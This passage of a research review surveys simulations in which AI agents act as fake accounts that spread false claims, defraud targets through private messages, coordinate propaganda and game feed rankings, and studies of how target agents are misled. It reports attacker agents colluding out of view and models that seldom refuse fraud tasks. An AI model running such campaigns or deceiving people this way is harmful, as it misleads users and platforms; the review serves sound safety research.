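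Bradley began with a clear lead. With 20 agents, that lead disappeared within five steps when the malicious agent was present. It also disappeared in the control run, though more slowly, so the loss can't be attributed to the malicious agent alone. With 100 agents, the run with the malicious agent looked much like the control. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that a larger population dilutes one attacker's influence. This is plausible, but they describe only one run per condition at each size, so chance could also explain the difference. The malicious agent was also set to visit the network ten times a day, while the others were set to visit five times.

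TrendSim shows all visitors the same page. They arrive in a surge that peaks and fades, as happens when news breaks, and comments with more likes appear higher up. A fake comment that gets early likes can therefore reach most later visitors without spreading from friend to friend. The attackers spread rumours, insult other users or try to undermine trust in society.

Zhang and colleagues scored simulated users' emotion and confidence in society from 0 to 1. Average emotion was 0.653 without attackers, 0.614 when attackers made up 10% of participants and 0.610 when they made up half. The smaller attack lowered the average almost as much as the larger one, but these results do not establish how many attackers are generally needed to do harm. The study covered only ten topics, scores varied between topics by much more than these differences (a standard deviation of about 0.2), and most of the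 drop came from topics with a positive tone.

### People or AI agents?

TrendSim's agents stand in for human users, whereas in an experiment on personal agents, the target agent is itself the subject. The same result can therefore be an error in one kind of study and a finding in the other.

Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier human experiment with simulated users in OASIS, giving some Reddit comments one dislike before the users saw them. The agents tended to add further dislikes or hold back likes, whereas people had been more likely to correct the score upwards. OASIS did not reproduce human behaviour here, but the result suggests that a fake dislike could influence AI agents more than it influences people. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so current agents may react differently.

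### How well models imitate people

The first doubt about using models in place of people is whether the models behave like people. Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 people and built an agent from each person's answers. Both groups then reacted to the same 30 posts. People gave about two more likes per post and agents wrote about two more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant. People also shared slightly more.

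This is encouraging about group averages, but it does not show that each agent behaved like the person it was built from, because two groups can give the same number of likes while liking different posts.

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared individual replies. They took 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X and had six models answer the same posts in their place. In one condition, the model received only an estimate of the person's political leaning. In the other, it received the person's username, profile text and 30 earlier posts.

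Longer user descriptions made the agents more consistent, but also made them exaggerate the people they imitated. DeepSeek's replies for Republican-leaning users matched their politics about 45% of the time with the short description and 95% with the longer one. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. About 13% of the human replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. With the longer description, some models also wrote more toxic replies than the people they imitated.

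The study covers only single replies about US politics, so it does not show how far the exaggeration extends to ordinary subjects or longer conversations. Automatic classifiers also assigned the political labels.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested whether language models could predict a person's next reply. They used three models with about eight billion parameters each and 650 test users in each of three languages. The predictions only weakly resembled the real replies. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored about 0.04 to 0.05 in English before they were trained on other users' replies and about 0.08 afterward.

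A low score is not surprising, since even a close friend could rarely predict someone's exact words. Examples of a user's past replies worked better than a written description, which is a more useful result because many simulations rely on written descriptions. Nudo and colleagues found that past posts can also produce caricatures. Both results can hold, because an agent can come closer to what a person would say and still say it too strongly.

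In Luxembourgish, training made the replies look more authentic while moving their meaning further from what the users had written. A simulated feed can therefore look convincing and still misrepresent its users. TrendSim's validation has this weakness because it relied largely on language models to score how well agents fitted their characters. Those models gave TrendSim's agents slightly higher marks than they gave a human expert who played the same roles. Their scores for how well the attackers' comments would escape detection also differed, with GPT-4 giving 0.77 out of 1 and Llama 3 giving 0.34.

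### Two simulators, opposite results

Results from different simulators can also conflict. In the million-agent run of OASIS, Yang and colleagues had the same account publish four true stories and a false version of each. For every pair, the false version led to more related posts. In MOSAIC, however, false news did worse than true news.

MOSAIC's feed contained nine true stories for every false one, so true news would have received more engagement in total even if every story had received the same amount. But true stories also received more engagement per story. Without fact-checking, the average true story received three to five times as many likes, shares and comments as the average false one, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, the averages were 0.77 for true stories and 0.24 for false ones.

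The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. MOSAIC used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training made these models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. Studies of people have found that false news spreads faster than true news, so MOSAIC's agents are poor substitutes for human users in this respect. If personal agents have the same reluctance, it would help protect them.

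The measures differ as well. Yang and colleagues counted a post as related to a story if the two shared enough distinctive words. A post debunking a false story could pass this test as easily as one repeating it, so their count measures how much attention the story attracted, not how many agents believed it.

### Small design choices with large effects

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much results depend on details that experimenters often treat as unimportant. They began by having two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They kept each player's character the same and changed only how the prompt presented it.

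GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain presentation and 23.0% with a more descriptive one, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. The largest difference across the formats tested was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek.

For three of the four models, the change in presentation had a larger effect when the model played against a copy of itself than when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies. GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 27 points against the programs and by 75 points against a copy, probably because each player reacted to the other's changed behaviour. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against a copy.

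In a second experiment, closer to a social feed, 100 agents with fixed opinions posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues described the agents' characters either in bullet points or in prose. Between the two formats, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. With prose, they interacted more often with agents who disagreed with them, and the network became less divided by opinion.

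An experimenter who counted only likes and replies would have noticed almost nothing. But whose posts an agent engages with, which those counts don't measure, matters a great deal in an attack. Among the other settings, how often agents acted affected the network with all four models, the length of their memory affected it with three, and the number of posts in the feed had little effect.

The experiments included no attackers, and opinions could not change, so they do not show that persuasion is equally fragile. They do make it hard to trust a result from one model and one prompt format. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers repeat simulations with varied settings and ask whether each setting represents something in the world. For example, how often agents visit a network is a real condition, so a result that depends on it may hold only for some platforms. But if an attack works only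 when the target agent's character is described in bullet points, the result probably comes from the prompt, because that formatting represents nothing in the world.

### When AI agents are the subject

An experiment about AI agents should give them a feed, tools and incentives that resemble those of agents in use, but the agents do not have to behave like people.

A simulated feed often contains a fixed set of posts, whereas a live platform keeps receiving new ones. Simulated agents also have fewer tools. An OASIS agent can search for posts and users inside the simulation, but its standard actions do not include checking a claim on the open web, sending an email or buying anything. An attack may therefore look more effective than it would be against an agent that could check claims elsewhere, and researchers cannot observe the damage a successful attack could do through tools such as email.

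Incentives are harder to reproduce. Simulators usually prompt the model to play a character with tastes and opinions, whereas an owner gives a personal agent a job to do. A model playing a gullible character is following its instructions when it believes a rumour, so its mistake reveals little about an agent whose owner wants accurate information.

Experimenters can narrow these gaps by putting real software into the simulation, as Puelma Touzel and colleagues did with the Mastodon server and Xing and colleagues did with OpenClaw. They can also use newer models, since the published runs of OASIS, MOSAIC, the Mastodon testbed and TrendSim used models from early 2025 or before.

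Models may still write the ordinary posts around the target agent, so some doubts about simulated people remain. Nudo and colleagues found that model-written replies became more repetitive than human ones as the collection grew. Clean posts that are too similar to one another could change how well a planted post competes. The Like Trap, for example, depends on clean posts being more varied than planted ones.

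### Measuring what an agent believes

Even a realistic simulation can produce wrong results if the experimenter misreads the posts. Usman and Williamson encountered this problem in 80 exploratory runs before their main experiment. To learn which measures against misinformation worked, they first had to count the agents that had accepted a false claim.

A keyword detector searched for posts containing all the important words of the claim. It found none, although some agents had closely restated the claim in other words. Comparing embeddings instead of keywords caught paraphrases but could not distinguish an agent that endorsed the claim from one that rejected it, because both posts were about the same claim.

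Finally, they had two language models judge each agent's position. The judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.258, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 24% of the labels. The judges even disagreed about the direction of the measures' effects. Usman and Williamson therefore declined to rank the measures and called for human labels or a properly tested method.

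Model judges can do better with a narrower question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that counted AI agents as wrong when they merely reported a teammate's error. Three later judges, asked whether an agent's text asserted a false statement, agreed with a kappa of 0.763. They agreed just as well, with a kappa of 0.775, on whether the text mentioned the false statement at all, so high agreement does not prove that a measure captures belief. The human labels that could test this were still pending.

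*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on an answer can depend on whether it sees what other agents wrote. The paper recommends running judges with and without that context, reporting each judge's results separately, and testing judges on answers of known quality.

In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), judges from two model families agreed closely on how to label one-sentence private answers, but public statements in open conversation were harder to classify. Agents sometimes endorse a claim indirectly, and a judge may miss it. The wording of the private question can still influence the answer.

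Experimenters can avoid judges by counting actions, as Xing and colleagues did when they recorded which planted posts an agent liked. But a like does not show why the agent gave it, and the agent's own explanation may not help. In MOSAIC, 77.8% of the reasons agents gave for ignoring something were positive in tone, as were 13.5% of their reasons for flagging a post. To find out whether the target agent trusts the unsafe plug-in, an experimenter could ask it one short question in private, then give it a chance to install the plug-in.

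## Simulated campaigns by groups of cooperating fake accounts

Fake accounts can divide the work of a campaign. One publishes a false claim, others like and repeat it, and another answers anyone who doubts it. Several teams have simulated such campaigns with AI agents as both attackers and targets.

Two of the simulations extend OASIS. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, 100 malicious agents spread false news among 900 ordinary ones or, in a second setting, help dishonest sellers in an online shop. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds private messages, which let ten fraudsters plan out of public view and persuade targets to send money.

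The other studies built or borrowed different platforms. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the University of Southern California, had ten accounts promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 others. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) set 80 agents with a fixed opinion against 200 that argued like Reddit users. The largest simulation was Capture the Narrative, an Australian competition in which students built bots to sway a fictional presidential election. Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026), in *On Capturing the Narrative*, describe how they organised it.

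| Study | Fake accounts and targets | Models | What the fake accounts shared | Outcome measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | 100 against 900 | Qwen2.5 7B, repeated with Llama 3.1 8B | The progress of their posts and lessons learned | Targets' likes, reposts and comments, or sales | Smaller groups, groups with a leader, no shared lessons |
| Ren and colleagues | 10 against 100, up to 100 against 1,000 | Fraudsters: DeepSeek-R1 and others. Targets: mostly Qwen2.5 32B | Private messages | Share of targets defrauded | The same group without private planning |
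| Orlando and colleagues | 10 against 40 | Llama 3.3 70B | A goal, then names, then a joint plan | Mutual support, hashtag use, spread of posts | The three levels of sharing |
| He and colleagues | 80 against 200 | Targets: language models with Reddit users' profiles | A fixed position to argue for | Opinions in the targets' posts | No fake accounts |
| Vassar and colleagues | Up to 40 bots for each of 108 teams, against 4,000 | Several language models for the voters | Whatever the students arranged | Opinions, votes and engagement | Two sides campaigned against each other |

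### How the accounts helped one another

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, each malicious agent could recognise its partners' posts in its feed. It also saw how much attention the group's posts were getting and concentrated on those that had received little. In one example, the group upvoted a false post and then spread the claim that many people believed it, which the group's own votes seemed to support.

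After acting, each agent also reviewed how the posts had performed, wrote down up to five general lessons and shared them with the group. The group did less harm when the researchers stopped agents from sharing lessons. When the platform put warnings on the group's posts, the agents wrote many more new posts, in more careful language, instead of continuing to comment on the old ones.

In both the false-news and shop simulations, groups without a leader did more damage than groups in which one agent assigned the tasks. The paper attributes this to the more varied tactics that agents tried without a leader. The result may also depend on how well a model with seven billion parameters can direct a hundred accounts.

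The fraudsters in the study by Ren and colleagues used public posts to attract attention, then moved to private conversations to gain a target's trust and ask for money. Partners could support a scheme in the public comments or approach the same target separately. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could plan with each other in private, they defrauded 41 of the 100 targets, compared with 17 when they could not. Without private planning, the share of private conversations with targets that ended in fraud also fell, from 60.2% to 35.0%.

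This difference is large compared with the variation elsewhere in the paper. For a weaker group running on DeepSeek-V3, the share of the same kind of target that lost money is 11%, 12% or 15% depending on the table, so a gap of a few points would mean little.

### How much coordination needs planning

Orlando and colleagues tested how much the accounts need to share before they act as a group. At the lowest level, the ten campaign accounts had the same goal but did not know who else was working towards it. At the next level, they knew their partners' names. At the highest level, they also met privately every five rounds to review how their posts had performed and propose tactics. Another agent then combined the proposals into a ranked plan. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

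| Average result | Shared goal only | Partners known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts' re-shares that went to partners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign accounts' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary accounts | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per campaign post by ordinary accounts | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
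| Posts in the chain of reactions that a campaign post started | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Most of the increase in mutual re-sharing came from agents knowing their partners' names, and planning added little. Some agents copied their partners without discussing a plan, explaining that they were re-sharing a post because their partners had already engaged with it.

However, partners' names alone may not explain the increased cooperation. The paper's main text describes the accounts as having no explicit coordination guidelines, but the appendix describes the prompt with partners' names as also containing explicit instructions to coordinate, which may have caused the increase.

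The campaign's messages, by contrast, converged mostly because the same model was given the same goal. Similarity was already 0.89 when the accounts did not know their partners, compared with about 0.62 among ordinary accounts, and planning raised it by only 0.02. This similarity could make a campaign easier to detect, but an operator can also get many accounts to agree without arranging any communication between them.

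The effect on ordinary accounts was smaller. They re-shared campaign posts more often as coordination increased, but they did not comment more, and the campaign did not attract a more diverse audience. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts at the lowest level of coordination and 54% at the highest. Those figures cover all accounts, so they may partly reflect the campaign accounts using their own hashtag more often. Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag does not mean agreeing with the campaign.

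With three runs per version, some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports very small p-values for some measures, but it treats posts or pairs of accounts from the same run as separate observations. More reassuringly, the university's article by Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, mentions a later, larger version with 500 agents that gave consistent results, though it provides no figures.

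### More accounts or more exposure?

A coordinated group may succeed because its accounts cooperate, or simply because it posts more and reaches more readers.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* comes closest to separating these explanations. It compared groups of 1 to 100 malicious agents while keeping the number of initial posts and the group's total interactions constant. Ordinary agents gave more likes, comments and reposts to many accounts that each acted rarely than to one account that acted often. Each additional account made less difference as the group grew.

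A single malicious agent reduced the spread of false news. The researchers think its activity led the ranking system to promote the posts the agent preferred and show other false posts less. A larger group interacted with more varied posts and avoided this problem.

But the same number of interactions can reach different numbers of readers. Each account in the simulation started with connections to about a tenth of the network, so a single malicious account was directly connected to about 100 others, while 100 malicious accounts had connections throughout the network. The larger group may have done better because more targets saw its posts, even if seeing several accounts agree made no difference to them.

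In the fraud study, the most successful group ran on DeepSeek-R1 and was also very active, writing 396 posts and 1,548 comments. The GPT-4o group wrote 204 posts and 193 comments and defrauded only 4% of targets. Each comment gave the post a newer timestamp, so the ranking system showed it again. Posting often was not enough by itself, since a group running on Qwen2.5 72B wrote 534 posts and defrauded just 2% of targets. That group wrote only 113 comments, so it may have failed because of weak persuasion, a lack of repeated exposure, or both.

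The comparison with and without private planning used the same model, which rules out a difference in general ability. But the fraudsters could choose how to divide their actions between posts, comments and private messages. Private planning may have helped them write better messages, send more of them or choose more receptive targets.

In separate tests, He and colleagues varied the number of fake accounts and how often they posted. Five or 20 accounts had no detectable effect on 200 targets, but an effect appeared at 40 accounts and was larger at 80. The effect of 80 accounts weakened when they posted only every fourth round and almost disappeared when they posted every eighth round. More accounts and more frequent posts both increase the total number of messages, so the amount of exposure could explain much of both results.

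One comparison between the tests suggests that the number of accounts may also matter. If an account publishes one post each time it acts, 20 accounts posting every round and 80 posting every fourth round both average 20 posts per round. Only the group of 80 had a detectable effect, and it was weakened. The tests were not designed to compare these two cases, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Wide reach can also make up for having few fake accounts. In a smaller group of 50 targets, He and colleagues used one fake account and varied how many targets could see its posts. Opposition to the majority view was 10.4% when nobody could see them, 23.4% when half could and 42.9% when everyone could.

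None of these simulations held constant how many times a target saw the claim, so they cannot show how much apparent agreement adds beyond repetition.

### Shifts in opinion and whether they last

In their main experiment, He and colleagues had 80 fake accounts argue against the initial majority opinion on each of four subjects for 50 rounds. The 200 targets had profiles drawn from Reddit users, including their initial opinions and how much those opinions had varied. A language model labelled each post as for, against or unclear. The control had the same targets but no fake accounts.

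| Subject | Opinion promoted | Final share without fake accounts | Final share with fake accounts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The paper summarises the effects as ranging from 12.5% to 33.2%, which leaves out the near-zero result for feminism. These figures are percentage-point changes rather than relative changes. The 33.2% figure, for example, is the rise in the share of targets opposed to capitalism, from 2.0% to 35.2%.

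He and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the existing consensus was weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their control runs do not fit this explanation well. Without fake accounts, 89.4% of the targets ended in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so the larger majority collapsed. Another feature of the subjects, or the model's own biases about them, may have mattered more.

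To see whether the effects lasted, the researchers removed the fake accounts partway through the discussion of abortion. After all 50 rounds, opposition was only 1 percentage point above the control if the accounts had left after round 10, but 5.5 points above it if they had left after round 30.

The size of the lasting effect is unclear, however. The paper describes removing the accounts after round 30 as statistically equivalent to keeping them for all 50 rounds, but the remaining 5.5 points would be less than half of the 12.5 points that keeping them added in the main experiment. Twenty rounds is also a short time for measuring persistence.

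An opinion can persist in a discussion without becoming a firm belief. The targets kept reading one another, so those that had repeated the fake accounts' arguments could still influence the rest. The experiment measured the targets' public posts and did not collect private answers. Some targets may have adapted their posts to the discussion without accepting the claim.

### The simulated election

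Capture the Narrative ran for four weeks on Legit Social, a platform its organisers had built for the competition. Vassar and colleagues report that all the voters were AI agents. Each of the 4,000 simulated citizens had a profile of 40 traits, including age, employment, opinions and political alignment. Seven more characters were journalists, columnists and politicians. Only the citizens could vote, but the students' bots could influence them.

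The organisers assigned the 108 teams alternately to the two candidates. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of all content on the platform. Mackey-Laws (2025) wrote in the university's account, *Inside the cyber competition that trains students*, that the teams moved the election result by almost two percentage points. The organisers' research paper does not give a figure for the swing.

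This result is hard to interpret because the teams worked against each other. Two effective campaigns could have cancelled out, leaving a small net change. The swing could also reflect a difference in skill or activity between the sides. Mackey-Laws does not explain what result the organisers used for comparison.

The organisers also wrote the probabilistic function that determined whether and how a voter's opinions changed after each interaction. If they had made opinions easier to change, the same posts could have produced a larger swing. The two-point figure therefore does not measure how readily a language model would change its own answer after reading the posts.

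The competition gives clearer evidence about visibility. According to one organiser, a team had one bot publish a post and its other 39 bots like it within minutes, which was enough to put the post at the top of the trending page. Other teams gave their bots separate roles, using some to attract attention and others to amplify the posts.

The scoring encouraged teams to post as much as possible. Whenever a citizen changed its opinion, every team whose posts it had read since its last change received credit, whether or not those posts had persuaded it. Teams also earned points for likes and reposts. Seven participants said they abandoned subtler plans and turned to spam after seeing what the platform rewarded.

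The winning team looked for undecided voters and addressed them directly. UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025) reports that teams qualified for the final through engagement points, and judges from outside companies then chose the winner. The team's victory therefore does not prove that addressing undecided voters directly moved the most votes.

### What the targets represent

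Most of the targeted agents represent people. The ordinary agents in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* and the fraud study have ages and personality traits, and are instructed to behave accordingly. Orlando and colleagues modeled theirs on Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election. When these agents fall for a false claim, they may simply be acting as the people they represent would.

The buyers in the online shop are closer to deployed agents. They also had personalities, but their instructions were to buy the best product at the lowest price, which an owner might reasonably ask of a shopping agent. Groups of fake buyers and dishonest sellers increased those sellers' sales and profits. But the targeted buyers ran on a small model, and a stronger agent might resist the same tactics.

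The fraud study supports this concern about small models. When the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters faced targets running on Qwen2.5 32B, 11% of the targets lost money. That share fell to 4% for targets running on the larger Qwen2.5 72B and 1% for those running on DeepSeek-V3. But more capable models were also generally better at fraud. The study did not test the stronger targets against the more successful DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters, so it does not show which side benefits more when both improve.

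Longer conversations also raised the risk. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of private conversations when the limit was five rounds, and in 60.2% when it was 40. A deployed agent that cannot send money or hold long private conversations with strangers would avoid much of this kind of fraud, though it could still repeat a false claim to its owner.

The evidence about the attackers applies more directly to real social networks, because an operator could use the same models to run fake accounts there. The attacking agents shared lessons, supported one another's posts and pursued harmful goals with little direction. Among the models that Ren and colleagues tested as fraudsters, only Llama 3.1 405B often avoided the task by doing nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in 0.3% of cases. Newer models may refuse more often, but an operator can choose an older one.

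The share of targets harmed also depends on how many targets an operator spreads the accounts across. Ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 12% of 100 targets (12 victims), 7.5% of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% of 500 (7 victims). The percentage falls partly because the same ten accounts have more targets to cover. Being one of many targets therefore offers an agent little protection if an operator directs all ten accounts at it.

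## Controlled experiments on false claims and apparent agreement

Smaller experiments can separate the effect of adding accounts from the effect of adding messages, which the simulated campaigns could not do. The experimenter sets who speaks, how often and to whom, then measures whether an agent accepts a false claim and whether several accounts influence it more than one does.

### A false claim in a ten-agent chat

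In the main experiment of *Believed but Not Said*, ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were attackers, who argued for the same false answer. In one conversation about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, three attackers insisted on Orchies, although the correct answer was Amsterdam.

The other agents, called benign agents, had ordinary personas such as a librarian or an engineer. Nobody warned them about attackers or asked them to check facts. Each agent spoke once per round, in a random order, and could see the previous five rounds. The attackers had instructions not to invent citations, so they could do little more than state their claims confidently and repeat them.

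The 143 questions came from CounterFact, PopQA and SimpleQA, three public collections. CounterFact supplies a false answer with each question. For the other two, the researchers used the answer to a similar question, so the false answer to a question about a birthplace was another place. They kept only questions for which a screening model almost never produced the false answer on its own, so if that answer appeared later, the attackers had probably introduced it.

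After every round, the researchers asked each benign agent, in a separate call, for a private one-sentence answer based on its knowledge and the discussion. A language model then labelled each answer true, false, mixed or uncertain, and only the clearly false answers counted as false.

| Attackers | Benign agents giving the false answer after 16 rounds | Range across models and question sets |
|---|---|---|
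| 0 | 0.6% | 3% at most |
| 1 | 44.8% | 19–74% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 27–81% |

A single attacker therefore misled almost half of the benign agents. In five of the six models tested, half of the eventual damage occurred in the first round. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its share of false answers was the lowest after one round, at 23%, but kept rising and ended as the highest. An agent that seems unaffected after one visit to a feed may therefore still be misled after several.

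Models that first answered correctly could still switch to a false answer in a discussion with attackers, and two models with the same initial accuracy switched at very different rates. GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's Hy3-preview each answered 85% of the CounterFact questions correctly before the discussion. With three attackers present, GPT-OSS-120B ended up with the false answer on 80% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Hy3-preview on 25%.

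The models included small, inexpensive ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small. Many of the questions were also about obscure subjects, on which a model's memory may well be wrong. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a stronger model would accept false claims about familiar subjects.

### What the agents said in public

The attackers' influence was much less visible in the agents' public messages than in their private answers. An exposed turn is a message that a benign agent wrote after at least one attacker had spoken. With three attackers, the agents' private answers were false in 51.6% of exposed turns, but their public messages endorsed the false answer in only 19.7%.

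When the private answer was false, the public message endorsed the claim in 34.3% of cases, ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2% and rejected it in 7.4%. In the conversation about the painter, a benign agent called Grace answered "Orchies" in private before speaking, but in the chat she only remarked on the discrepancy and asked Carol whether there was a reason for it.

This gap could have come from the method, and the researchers tested several ways in which it might have.

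Timing seems to explain little of the mismatch between agents' public statements and their false private answers. The private question came after the round, so an agent might have spoken while it still held the true answer and changed its mind later in the round. But 87.7% of the false private answers had also been false before the round. Even when no other message came between the public statement and the private answer, agents with a false private answer ignored the claim or hedged in 54–56% of turns, compared with 57.8% overall.

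Because the private question mentioned the discussion, the agents might also have been summarising it rather than giving their own answers. On a sample of the saved conversations, the researchers asked again for the answer the agent thought correct, and told it that it could disagree with the others. The share of false answers fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. The researchers also asked what the group had concluded. Of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true one as their own, so the agents could tell the two questions apart.

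The labels remained a concern because a model had assigned them. To check them, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is from a different model family than the first judge and all the agents, relabel 200 private answers. The two judges agreed on 87.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. Correcting for the differences lowered the final figure with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. The check covered only private answers, so the first judge may still have missed indirect endorsements in the chat. If it did, the gap between private and public answers is smaller than measured.

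Most earlier research had found the opposite, with more agreement in public than in private. People who face a unanimous majority often agree aloud but keep their own opinion, and *Believed but Not Said* cites several studies, including *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), in which language models did the same. The results may differ because the three attackers were a minority, and minorities in human groups tend to change private judgements more than public behaviour. An owner who checks only what an agent posts could miss most of the influence on it.

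The attack altered only the text in the agent's context, so a false private answer does not mean the model has permanently changed. Without that text, the same model would presumably answer as before. The effect lasts longer in a personal agent that saves its conclusions to a memory file.

### Why the other agents did not help

To test whether agents in a group correct one another, the researchers put one attacker in a chat with one benign agent and compared the result with the ten-agent group on the same questions. When alone with the attacker, 45.6% of benign agents ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3% in the group. The difference was not statistically significant.

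The attacker wrote half the messages in the pair and a tenth of them in the group. But it posted once per round in both cases, so each benign agent read the same number of false messages. Adding eight more benign agents reduced the damage by only about a seventh.

The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 83.3% of the time alone and 45.9% in the group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it 46.7% of the time alone and 70.7% in the group. Each figure is based on only 30 questions, but the same group setting seems to reduce false answers in one model and increase them in another.

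Protection was weak partly because agents with the right answer often did not state it. They rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their exposed turns, and in most of the others they ignored it or hedged.

Benign agents also passed the false answer on. With three attackers, a benign agent that had not yet adopted the false answer had a 9% chance of doing so in a given round if no other benign agent had, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Part of this increase may be due to differences between the questions, because a false answer that is easy to believe will convince many agents even if they don't copy one another. But if agents do copy one another, an operator needs few fake accounts, because the genuine accounts of the first agents to accept the claim provide the rest of the apparent agreement.

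An agent's public statements were another warning sign. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim had switched to the false answer by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The experiment doesn't show that endorsing the claim caused the switch, since agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to do both.

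All ten agents in each conversation ran on the same model, so they probably shared many of the same weaknesses. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), researchers kept an attacker on the debate panel and added an honest agent from another model family. In every setting they tried, this reduced the final damage compared with a panel from one family. A public feed probably contains several kinds of model as well as people, so an agent may receive more correction there than in a chat among ten copies of one model.

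### One account or four with the same exposure

In the ten-agent chat, three attackers were more persuasive than one (60.5% versus 44.8%), but either more voices or more repetition could explain the increase. Each attacker spoke once per round, so over 16 rounds three attackers sent 48 messages, while one sent 16. The three attackers also faced seven benign agents instead of nine.

Usman and Williamson designed their experiment to remove this ambiguity. They put 12 honest agents on a small simulated network for six rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a short post, stated its position on a question of platform policy and voted on other agents' posts. The four questions included whether platforms should label AI-made content and whether feeds should be chronological by default.

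The attack ran in two versions. In one, a single account wrote one post per round, and all 12 agents saw it. In the other, four accounts each wrote their own version of the same argument, and the software rotated these posts among the readers. In both versions, each feed after the first round contained one attacker post and four honest ones, so exposure was matched at 12 × 5 = 60 attacker impressions per run.

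Positions ran from −3 (strongly opposed) to +3 (strongly in favour). At the start, the 12 agents were spread evenly across the six levels other than neutral. The outcome was how far their average position moved in the attacker's direction:

change in alignment = average(d × final position) − average(d × initial position)

Here d is +1 if the attacker argues for the proposal and −1 if it argues against. If the attacker argues against and one agent moves from +1 to −1 while the other 11 stay the same, the change is 2/12, or about 0.17.

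Usman and Williamson fixed the protocol before they saw the results. They ran 448 trials on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the trials had no attacker. The other half formed 112 pairs that compared one account with four, using the same model, question and random seed within each pair.

| Models | Matched comparisons | Advantage of four accounts over one | 95% interval |
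|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 64 | +0.057 | −0.009 to 0.125 |
| Three larger versions | 48 | −0.040 | −0.113 to 0.035 |

Neither result differs reliably from zero, and they point in opposite directions. The advantage in the small models would be equivalent to one of the 12 agents moving about two thirds of a step. Even the top of that interval corresponds to a total of one and a half steps across all 12 agents, so a large advantage is unlikely in these conditions.

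The researchers had also decided in advance that an advantage would count as general only if it appeared in at least three of the four small models and two thirds of the questions. Three of the small models leaned that way, but only two of the four questions did. Among the larger models, one of three leaned towards an advantage, and the larger Qwen model moved significantly further with a single account.

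This comparison also leaves untested the important case where an agent sees several attacker posts in the same feed. Here, no agent saw more than one at a time. The four accounts could seem to agree only if an agent connected posts from different rounds, and nothing in the feed encouraged it to. An operator with four accounts would normally try to fill one thread with posts from all of them.

The two versions also differed in wording, because the four accounts produced four phrasings and the single account produced one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of varied phrasing from the effect of multiple accounts. The main comparison is also between two attacks, so it does not show whether either one influenced the agents at all. If the argument is unpersuasive, posting it from four accounts is unlikely to outperform posting it from one.

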